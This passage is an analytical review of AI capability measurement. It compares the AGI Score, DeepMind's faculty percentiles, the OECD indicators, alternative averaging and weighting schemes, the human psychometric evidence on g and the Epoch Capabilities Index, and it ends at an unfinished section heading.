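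One advantage of using CHC theory's list of domains is that nobody designed it around a particular AI model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a developer can't pass by excelling only in a favourable subset of the domains, because the list was fixed in advance. The same paper distinguishes the origin of CHC theory from later choices, such as how to adapt the tests for machines and how to weight the results.

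Those later choices affect both what the AGI Score covers and how much each ability counts. The score leaves out six of McGrew's 16 abilities, mostly physical and sensory ones such as touch and smell. It also splits long-term storage and retrieval, a single ability on McGrew's list, into two domains that together make up 20% of the total. Counting them as one domain, scored as their average, would leave nine domains and raise GPT-5 from 57% to 61%. Planning makes up a tenth of the reasoning domain, so a model that couldn't plan at all would lose just one percentage point of the total.

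The domains also overlap in practice. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do 15 to 40 points better on a visual IQ test when they get the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. Weak visual perception can therefore lower a model's scores for reasoning and working memory as well as for vision. This is construct-irrelevant variance if the reasoning domain is meant to measure reasoning alone.

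Factor analysis detects abilities by the differences between people. If nearly all adults could do something equally well, that ability would not show up in the data, however essential it was. CHC theory describes very well how people differ, but it is less certain that it lists everything an AI model would need in order to do what people do.

### The missing scores for 2026

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so its profile no longer describes the best models. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published AGI Score for any 2026 model.

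In September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that "AGI has arrived" with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with a long list of proposed tests. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

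According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-authored the AGI Score, argued against Huang using ten requirements from a bet instead of the score. A measure is little help in settling such an argument if people have to apply it by hand and nobody has applied it to the model in dispute.

### Two frameworks without a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. The AGI Score also has ten domains, but their contents differ. Here, planning falls under a separate faculty,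 executive functions. Speed isn't a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately.

In their method, testers give the AI system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They then work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is ten percentiles with uncertainty estimates, and no overall score.

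A percentile has a clearer meaning than a score expressed as a percentage of an imagined well-educated adult's, but ten percentiles together are easy to misread. A system at the human median on every faculty would outperform half of the sample on each one, though not the same half each time. If scores are normally distributed and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only one person in eleven scores below the system on all ten. Likewise, only one in eleven scores above the median on all ten, so a rule that required this of an AI system would set a standard that most people fail.

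So far the framework is mainly a plan. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with three hypothetical systems. They find large gaps in the existing benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks are public, so models may have seen the questions. They also insist that cognitive tests can't replace testing a system on the work it will do.

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover nine areas. Two of them, robotic intelligence and the manipulation of objects, cover physical abilities that the AGI Score omits. The other seven are vision, language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition with critical thinking, and knowledge with learning and memory. Each area has a five-level scale, with level 5 representing full human capacity, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Experts place systems on the scales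 by comparing test results and examples with written descriptions. In the beta version, the most advanced language models were at about level 3 for language, and ChatGPT-4o was at level 2 for social interaction.

Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2 for social interaction. AIBO has a body, a basic identity and some social perception but is poor at social problem solving, whereas ChatGPT has a strong social memory and no body. So even a single scale in a profile can combine very different strengths. The OECD's experts had a similar difficulty rating problem solving, because language models could accept problems in everyday language (level 3) but were "more at level 1" in the kinds of problems they could handle.

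These levels describe older models than those now in use, and the beta version needs a regular procedure for updating them. The indicators are still useful in a way that a single total would not be. OECD (2026) mapped them to occupations and found that some jobs are most exposed to language and reasoning systems, and others to robotics and machine vision. A policymaker planning retraining for warehouse workers would learn little from an average of the two.

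### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Many decisions still need one number, or at least a yes or no. The AGI Score is an arithmetic mean, so ten extra points in mathematics cancel out ten missing points in memory. Decision theorists call this compensation. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however good it is at mathematics. Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with the power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p. For ten domain scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is:

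M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores lower the result more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. An example with two invented models and two abilities shows the effect.

| Average | p | Model scoring 50 and 50 | Model scoring 90 and 10 |
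| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 50 | 18 |
| Lowest score | towards −∞ | 50 | 10 |

Since no single p is obviously right, Fourati averages the results over every p from −1 to 1. By that measure, GPT-5's score drops from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's figures for GPT-5 average 58%, one point more than the published total.) The geometric mean alone gives GPT-5 16%. The idea has precedents outside AI, including the Human Development Index, which switched to a geometric mean in 2010.

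GPT-5's zero causes trouble for this remedy. A geometric mean with a zero in it is zero, whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number, 0.000001 on a scale from 0 to 1. On GPT-5's published profile, the nine other scores multiply to about 0.00726, and the geometric mean is:

(0.00726 × 0.000001)^(1/10) ≈ 0.15

If the zero becomes 0.01 instead, the result is 0.39, even though GPT-5 hasn't changed. Fourati's combined measure also rises on the same profile, from about 23% to about 36%. Fourati's main formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where the original replacement number would give a geometric mean of only about 10%.

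No test could establish which replacement is right. If a model answers all 100 questions wrong, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. Replacing the zero with 0.03 gives a geometric mean of 43%. The headline result therefore depends heavily on a number chosen to keep the formula usable.

Stricter averages also give strange results for people. A deaf adult with full marks in nine domains and zero in auditory processing would have an arithmetic mean of 90%. The geometric mean would be 25%, using the value Fourati substitutes for zero. Few people would accept 25% as a measure of that person's general intelligence. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on each other, so extreme imbalance goes with impairment. That is plausible for working memory and reasoning, but it doesn't show that every domain on the list is indispensable.

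Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so a score of 50% on a harder test would have made a different average look right.

Which average is appropriate depends on the tasks. Treat each score as a success rate. If each task needs only one ability, and all ten come up equally often, the arithmetic mean is the share of tasks the model can do. If every task needs all ten abilities, and they succeed or fail independently, the success rate is the product of the ten scores, which is zero for GPT-5. Real work mixes tasks that need few abilities with tasks that need many. Answering a legal question may not require remembering last week, but running a legal case does. A study of which abilities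 jobs need together would be better evidence about whether strength in one ability can compensate for weakness in another than a general principle that intelligence must be balanced.

The dispute also matters less near the top of the scale. A model at 95% has lost only five points, so it must have at least half marks in every domain, whereas a model at 90% could still have a zero in one. Even at 95%, a model could fail completely at planning, which is worth one point. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and expressed more confidence in that forecast in a later note on Khoja and Hiscott's article.

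Khoja and Hiscott themselves advise readers to look at where models fall short, and say that a system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link." This is close to Fourati's position, and it is a reason to read the profile whatever average is reported with it.

### Equal weights

Giving each of the ten domains a weight of 10% assumes that they all matter equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, rejects that assumption. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on experience. Reynolds proposes weighting the domains by how central they are, judged mainly by how closely each ability correlates with *g* in people. The example weights range from 6% for speed to 14% for reasoning.

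Reynolds's weights give long-term memory storage only 7%, less than its share in the AGI Score, even though GPT-5's lack of memory was the main example of what equal weights get wrong. With these weights, GPT-5 rises from 57% to about 64%. Memory storage gets little weight because it follows *g* less closely than reasoning does, but Reynolds's objection to equal weights was about what a mind can't do without. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and would revise them after experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the others. Until then, the suggestion to publish the score under several sets of weights seems sensible.

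Another objection is that a single test can miss changes over time. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. A single test today would record only the 70%. Reynolds would therefore repeat the tests after delays and with aids removed, and report separately whether the profile keeps its shape, whether the model retains newly taught facts and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

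Some conclusions hold despite these disagreements. GPT-5 matches or beats GPT-4 in every one of the ten domains, so its overall score will be at least as high with any set of weights and any power mean. The choice of average matters when each model is better in some domains, or when someone wants to know how far a model is from the human level. A regulator can check which situation applies by comparing the two models' domain scores before debating which formula to use.

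### Can any finite test represent general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no finite test can represent general ability, whereas all of these measures assume that a list of tests can if experts choose it well. The argument is strongest on the question of what would complete the list. A mathematics benchmark can be incomplete because there is a subject it is supposed to cover, but "everything" has no such boundary. The choice of tests therefore reflects what the people choosing them found important, familiar or easy to mark. Adding an eleventh domain doesn't bring the list measurably closer to completion, since nobody knows how long the complete list would be. Calling such a selection "general" gives it authority it hasn't earned.

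The three maps above give this some support. The experts who made them all had human abilities in mind, but they still disagree about the basics. Social ability is one of nine areas for the OECD and one of ten faculties for Burnell and colleagues. In the AGI Score, it appears mainly as theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think), which makes up 2% of the total.

In response, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluators measure generality instead of intelligence. They argue that people who test models for intelligence tend to assume that some fixed set of tasks captures it and that it is a real property behind the scores. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks, called Q. Measuring it requires neither assumption, because the tasks can change as people's needs change and evaluators don't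 have to explain what produces a model's success.

Their proposal requires far fewer philosophical assumptions, but the sampling problem remains because someone still has to choose Q. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators would need "a diverse and representative sample of tasks", and Raji and colleagues say evaluators can't have such a sample for general ability. Legg and Hutter's formula had the same problem, since someone had to choose the weights on environments. The proposal's practical advantage is that an evaluator can tie Q to something observable. A hospital, for example, could sample from last year's administrative work and make a claim about that work alone.

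Dhar and colleagues also want to know how success changes with difficulty. Two models might both solve half of the tasks, one by solving all the easy ones and the other by succeeding at random. The first is easier to rely on. They summarise this with a formula in which ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty weighted by success:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, generality = 1/S

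Used alone, the formula can give a weaker model a higher generality score. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing beyond has S = 0.82 and a generality of 1.22, while one that does the same up to difficulty 8 has S = 6.5 and a generality of only 0.15. The curve is informative, but this summary of it would mislead a regulator who didn't also look at the level of performance.

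Defenders of partial measures can accept much of Raji and colleagues' argument, because most of them don't claim to measure "everything". Hendrycks and colleagues restrict the AGI Score to cognitive abilities that well-educated people often have, and say it doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point and expect AI systems to have some cognitive processes that humans lack. Khoja and Hiscott see the main benefits as letting people who disagree about AGI argue about the same thing and showing researchers which skills are missing. None of these uses requires a complete list of abilities. For example, GPT-5's zero for memory storage was informative whether or not the other nine domains covered the rest of the mind.

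The reply is much weaker for a score of 100%, which Hendrycks and colleagues say signifies AGI. That interpretation assumes that a system with the tested abilities also has the untested ones. Psychologists make a similar assumption when they use a short IQ test, and they can support it with data on how people's abilities correlate. A person with full marks in mathematics and no ability to form new memories would be a rare neurological case. GPT-5 had that profile, so we can't assume that the correlations found in people hold for AI models.

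## Human intelligence testing: a century of evidence on partial measures

Psychologists have used partial measures of intelligence since the early twentieth century and have tested many of the assumptions behind a short IQ test. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Charles Spearman compared children's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination. All 15 correlations between these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. Researchers have since found this pattern, called the positive manifold, in almost every varied set of mental tests given to people.

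Spearman explained the pattern with a general factor, *g*, that contributes to every test, plus a separate factor for each test. On this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with *g*. Classics had a loading of 0.958 and mathematics 0.750, so their predicted correlation is 0.72, and the observed one was 0.70. For pitch (0.673) and music (0.646), the predicted correlation is 0.43, and the observed one was 0.40. The six loadings reproduce all 15 correlations to within 0.06.

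Larger and more varied test batteries fit the model less well. Verbal tests, for example, correlate with each other more strongly than *g* alone would predict, which is why the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory has a layer of broad abilities under *g*. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. So even a perfect measure of *g* would leave about half of the variation in people's test results unexplained.

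### Does the choice of tests matter?

Spearman thought that the content of a test hardly mattered, a principle known as the "indifference of the indicator". He wrote that, for finding out how much *g* a person has, "any test will do just as well as any other", provided that it correlates with *g* equally highly. These correlations can differ widely. In one Scottish sample, a vocabulary test had a *g* loading of 0.83 and a symbol-copying test only 0.48. Later defenders of the principle, such as Arthur Jensen, made the more practical claim that any two batteries will yield the same *g* if both are large and diverse.

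To check this, researchers have to give several independent batteries to the same people. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave three batteries, with 42 tests in all, to 436 adults from a Minnesota study of twins raised apart. The three general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher. Their follow-up, *Still just 1 g* (2008), repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between general factors were at least 0.95. The exception was the Cattell Culture Fair Test, whose correlations with the other batteries were as low as 0.77. It has only four reasoning tasks, all very similar in method.

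This is probably the best evidence that a partial measure can stand in for general intelligence. It also suggests that this works because the tests are varied. The four AI benchmarks in the regulator's formula all consist of short written problems, so they look more like the Culture Fair Test than like the batteries whose results agreed.

Beier, Kell and Lang (2019), in *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, nevertheless reject the indifference of the indicator. They argue that a general factor reflects the particular tests used to derive it, so a factor from a battery heavy on knowledge may differ from one based on reasoning puzzles. Johnson agrees with them, despite having produced the strongest evidence for the principle. Beier and colleagues accept that factors from large batteries correlate almost perfectly, so their objection is limited to small or narrow batteries. Most people use such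 batteries in practice, since few employers can give every applicant 10 to 20 tests.

Johnson's correlations are also between statistical factors, with measurement error removed. People's actual scores agree less well. Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, compared shorter and longer IQ scores from the same battery for 5,560 people. The two scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.95, and their averages were almost identical. But an individual's two scores differed by 3.7 to 8.1 points on average, depending on the battery, and one person's differed by 39.

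These findings are compatible. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so if two scores correlate at 0.76, the differences between them have a standard deviation of:

15 × √[2 × (1 − 0.76)] ≈ 10.4

For a normal distribution, the average size of the difference is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 8.3 points, close to what Grieder and colleagues observed. A short test can therefore be accurate enough for comparing groups and still put an individual on the wrong side of an IQ cut-off, which is a serious matter in courts that use them.

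Partial measures also seem to work less well for very able people. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that the average correlation between subtests was about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78, but about 0.4 among those above 122. Under the domain-sampling formula, the average score on four randomly chosen tests would correlate 0.95 with the whole domain in the low group and 0.85 in the high group. If something similar holds for AI models, a short battery would be least reliable for the most capable models, where regulators most want to use it.

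### Four explanations for the same correlations

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Hardly anyone disputes the regularity, but there are at least four proposed explanations for it, and three of them do not involve a single capacity.

Spearman proposed that one underlying capacity affects every test. Godfrey Thomson replied that the mind might consist of many small, independent processes, with each test drawing on a sample of them. Two tests would then correlate because their samples overlap. The mutualism model proposes that abilities start out independent but help each other grow, as when a large vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason. Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory modifies Thomson's idea. As *Modern Assessments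 of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* describes it, tests draw on general-purpose processes more often than on specialised ones, so most of the overlap comes from the general-purpose ones.

Correlations can't show which explanation is right, because all three can produce the same correlation. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.5. A single cause produces this if half of the variance in each test comes from *g*. Thomson's model produces it if the tests share half of their processes. Mutualism produces it if each ability's final level is its own starting value plus about 0.27 times the other ability's final level, and the starting values are independent and vary equally. With a multiplier of m, the correlation is 2m/(1 + m²).

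Now suppose someone trains the first ability alone until its score rises by 10 points. The models make different predictions about the second score.

| Explanation | Why the tests correlate | Rise in the second score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single cause | Both depend on *g* | None, if the training only affects what is specific to the first test |
| Sampling | They share half of their processes | 5 points, if the training improves all the first test's processes equally |
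| Mutualism | Each ability helps the other to grow | About 2.7 points, after some delay |
| Process overlap | Both rely on the same general-purpose processes | None if the training only affects specialised processes, more if it reaches the shared ones |

The evidence for mutualism is mixed. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit et al., 2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this, unlike the rival models the study tested. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. But neither study trained only one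 ability to see whether the other improved, so something else, such as good schooling, could have driven both.

Training experiments, however, count against any model in which training one ability readily improves the rest. In 2016, Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme combined the results of 87 publications on working-memory training. People improved on tasks like the ones they had practised, but showed no convincing improvement in reasoning or other less closely related skills. Still, a few weeks of practice may be too little to reveal an effect that builds up over a childhood.

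*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017) lists problems with the older theories. A century of research has produced no agreement on what *g* is or how it works in the brain. Thomson's model does not easily explain why scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards, two obviously related tasks, often correlate only modestly, or why brain damage can remove one ability and spare the others. All the explanations might be partly right.

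Psychologists who only want to rank people can mostly ignore this dispute, because ordinary upbringing and schooling develop many abilities together and the usual correlations hold. It matters when a child has been coached on reasoning puzzles, because a high score may then be weak evidence of the child's other abilities. The same problem can arise with AI models, which developers routinely train on particular skills.

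### How well test scores predict job performance

In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability correlates 0.51 with job performance in jobs of medium complexity, based on US government data on more than 32,000 employees. Their estimates were 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for unskilled ones. For two decades, many psychologists took this as proof that a general test was the best single way to choose employees.

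Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered the estimate to 0.31. They mostly disagreed with the earlier work about range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the correlation is lower among employees than it would be among all applicants. Earlier researchers had corrected for this in every study. But most of the studies tested existing employees who hadn't been hired on the basis of that test, so Sackett and colleagues argued that the employees' range of scores was probably close to that of all applicants.

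Statistical corrections can nearly double the correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings. Suppose the raw correlation is 0.25 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.60. Adjusting for the unreliable ratings gives 0.25/√0.60, or about 0.32. If the employees' scores also vary only two-thirds as widely as applicants' scores, adjusting for that raises the correlation to about 0.46.

In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth objected in 2023 that employers have already selected their current employees, often by methods related to ability, and that some of the weakest have since left. Sackett and colleagues think such indirect selection usually narrows the range only slightly. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues looked only at studies from this century and found a corrected correlation of just 0.22, perhaps because jobs have changed since the older studies, many of which were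 more than 50 years old.

If test scores and job performance are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two random applicants will be the better worker 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22. Even a correlation of 0.22 can be useful to an employer hiring thousands of people, but none of these correlations justifies much confidence about one person. AI evaluators who cite IQ tests as a model of successful prediction should probably cite the lower estimates as well.

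Testing specific abilities adds little across a wide range of jobs. *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths* puts the usual gain at about two percentage points of explained variance. The gain is larger when the ability matches the work, such as perceptual speed for a job that requires quick reactions to simple signals. Johnson (2018), in *A Tempest in A Ladle*, concludes that general measures suit general, long-term purposes and specific measures suit specific, immediate ones. By that rule, someone who wants to know whether an AI model can find security flaws should test it on that task.

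### The Flynn effect

IQ scores rose by about three points per decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Test publishers regularly reset the average to 100, which hid the rise until the work of the political scientist James Flynn made it widely known. The gains were uneven across subtests. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on Similarities, which asks what two things have in common, but only about four on Vocabulary and two each on Arithmetic and Information.

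A simple model shows why this is a problem for the view that *g* rose. Psychologists often write a person's score on subtest i as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's level on the underlying factor, λᵢ is the subtest's loading, αᵢ is the score expected when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is everything else. If only the factor rises, by Δ, each subtest score should rise by λᵢΔ. In the Scottish sample, Vocabulary had a loading of 0.83 and Similarities 0.80, so a rise in *g* should have improved both by nearly the same amount and cannot explain the sixfold difference between their gains.

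A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the underlying factor have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. *Are Intelligence Tests Measurement Invariant Over Time?* (Jelte Wicherts and colleagues, 2004) compared people born in different periods, using five existing data sets on Dutch adults, schoolchildren and secondary-school students, Danish conscripts, and Estonian children tested in the 1930s and the 1990s. Invariance failed in all five. On some subtests, people in the later group scored higher than people in the earlier group with the same factor levels, so the rise in scores between groups could not come only from a rise in the general factor or the other factors the tests were meant to measure.

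Rising IQ scores may still reflect a real improvement. Flynn argued that modern life had taught people to sort the world into abstract categories. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have answered that dogs hunt rabbits, whereas a child today would say that both are mammals. This habit is useful, but acquiring it doesn't improve every mental ability.

The tests stayed positively correlated throughout this period and still ranked people within each generation, but comparisons between generations were misleading. The same could easily happen with AI benchmarks. An index might rank this year's models correctly while exaggerating how much more capable they are than models from three years ago.

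### What IQ tests leave out

A person can score well on an IQ test and still reason badly. The psychologist Keith Stanovich set out the evidence in *What Intelligence Tests Miss* (2009). In one experiment he ran with Richard West, American students read about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban the car when it was German, but only about 51% thought Germany should ban it when it was American. Students with higher scores on the SAT, a college entrance exam that correlates strongly with IQ, were just as biased as the others.

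Stanovich's explanation is that people taking an IQ test are told when to think hard, while in everyday life they usually aren't. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) likewise describes intelligence as a person's maximum capacity, as distinct from what the person usually does. It cites a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and how much people typically engage in intellectual activity.

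However, the gap between intelligence and rationality may be smaller than Stanovich's examples suggest. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built a long test of rational thinking, and its total score correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7, roughly as strongly as many IQ subtests correlate with *g*. Individual biases can be nearly independent of IQ even if rational thinking as a whole is not, so a tester who cares about one bias needs to test for it.

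### Giving human tests to machines

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop using human tests to measure traits in AI models. It compares the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Human tests have a similar limitation because their makers choose and score the questions according to how people answer them. To interpret a model's score as they would a person's, testers would first have to show measurement invariance between people and models.

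Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a personality questionnaire that they gave 100 times to GPT-4. One item asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive. In people, open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variance in answers to this item, but in GPT-4 the corresponding factor explained only about 6%. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

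The general argument is stronger than this experiment. Random variation between runs of one model differs greatly from variation between people, and Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. Personality items also have no right answer, unlike questions on an intelligence test. A better comparison would use many different models, whose scores have their own general factor.

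Human tests leave out whatever their makers can take for granted in people. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, yet an American judge later penalised three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI tool had invented. The exam does not test whether candidates invent cases, because people who know the law rarely do. GPT-4's score fairly reflected its performance on the exam questions, but it was not evidence that the model had the other abilities and habits of a lawyer.

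Gignac and Szodorai raise another difficulty. An intelligence test is supposed to be new to the person taking it. Ideally, the person doesn't even know what kind of question to expect. A model that has trained on thousands of similar questions may be showing what they call "artificial achievement". The same goes for a child whose parents bought the test in advance, but psychologists can usually prevent that.

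Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a chapter for the OECD, gives six reasons against using human tests directly on AI. They include the lack of measurement invariance, the ease of building a system for one test, and the very different amounts of data and computing power that machines use. Another reason was that different AI systems usually passed different tests, whereas one person could take them all. This is much less true now that a single language model can attempt nearly any written test.

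Hernández-Orallo would still reuse parts of human testing. The proposal starts with a list of 14 abilities drawn from human psychology, animal research and AI, including navigation, planning, and understanding other minds. Two abilities count as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other, even if they always occur together in people. Experts then link each test to all the abilities it requires, since hardly any test measures only one.

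Evaluators would also have to rewrite the tests to remove shortcuts, which is hard. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which noun a pronoun refers to, and its designers expected the answers to require common sense, but AI systems learned to exploit patterns in the wording. Researchers replaced it with a much larger version, and new models soon did well on that too. Alternatively, evaluators could let developers train a system in a simulated environment and reveal the test tasks only afterwards. The Animal-AI Olympics did this with tasks adapted from experiments on animals.

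Finally, Hernández-Orallo wants scores on a scale that doesn't depend on who takes the test, and would compare machines with people only as a last resort. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles depend on how much people differ. If nearly all adults remember yesterday's conversation about equally well, a machine slightly worse than average could rank near the bottom and one slightly better near the top, even though the two would perform almost equally well.

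## Correlation studies across AI models

Thousands of models have been scored on the same benchmarks, so researchers can check directly whether AI abilities are correlated, as human abilities are. They treat each model like a person taking a set of mental tests and look for a general factor in the scores. Nearly every study finds one, but researchers agree much less about what it is.

### Finding a general factor in a table of scores

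Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more spread out. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most under the same constraint while being uncorrelated with all the earlier components.

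If every pair of K benchmarks correlates at r, the first component's share of the total variance is:

share = [1 + (K − 1)r] / K

If every pair among four benchmarks correlates at 0.90, the first principal component explains 92.5% of the variance. If the four don't correlate at all, it still explains 25%, so the percentage can mislead anyone who doesn't know how many benchmarks were used. With a large number of equally correlated benchmarks, the share is close to the correlation itself.

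Factor analysis uses the same table but splits each score into a part that depends on a common factor and a remainder, as in the formula for IQ subtests. The remainder covers whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as an awkward answer format. A principal component mixes the two parts, while a factor should contain only the first. Some studies therefore report a share of the total variance and others a share of the common variance (the variance the benchmarks have in common), so their figures aren't comparable. If an analyst extracts just one factor, it accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

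Analysts often use parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. They generate many random tables the same size as the real one and keep a component only if it is larger than 95% of its counterparts in the random tables. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for 96 model configurations scored on the same 12 benchmarks (one model can appear several times under different settings). Each benchmark was rescaled to a variance of 1, for a total of 12. The first component accounted for 9.53 of that total, or 79%, which was above its cutoff of 1.79. The second accounted for 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57, so Zhu kept one factor.

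### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most tables of AI benchmark scores are missing many results. Developers stop running old benchmarks once leading models score close to 100%, and the newest benchmarks are too hard to distinguish between older models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that may have no benchmark in common. Anthropic uses an index of this type in its safety decisions.

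The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, gives each model one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Scores are near zero far below that point (or near the guessing rate, on a multiple-choice test) and near 100% far above it. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from one extreme to the other over a narrow range of capability.

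Scores from models tested on more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. If two benchmarks have a slope of 1 and a model scores 73% on the older and 27% on the newer, then by the formula its capability is 1 unit above the older benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the newer one's. The newer benchmark is therefore 2 units harder. So an early model that scored 50% on the older benchmark is 2 units less capable than a recent model that scored 50% on the newer one, even though the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

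A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The original paper covered about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and Epoch AI has since extended the index to 41 benchmarks and added separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. The scale has no natural zero, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

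The links are weakest at the frontier. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 1% is 4.6 units below the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 2% is 3.9 units below. That one-point difference moves the estimate by 0.7 units, compared with 0.04 units near a score of 50%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well. If only a few models connect two groups of benchmarks, and developers trained those models specifically for the newer group, that group would look too easy, and every model tested only on it would get a capability estimate that is too low.

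Epoch AI's index gives each model a single number whether or not there is a single ability behind it. Epoch can check how well that number reproduces the benchmark scores, and reports a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its component benchmarks, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. High correlations are expected because the benchmarks are part of the index, but the index clearly misses much of the variation in scores on a benchmark that correlates at only 0.46.

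### What the factor studies found

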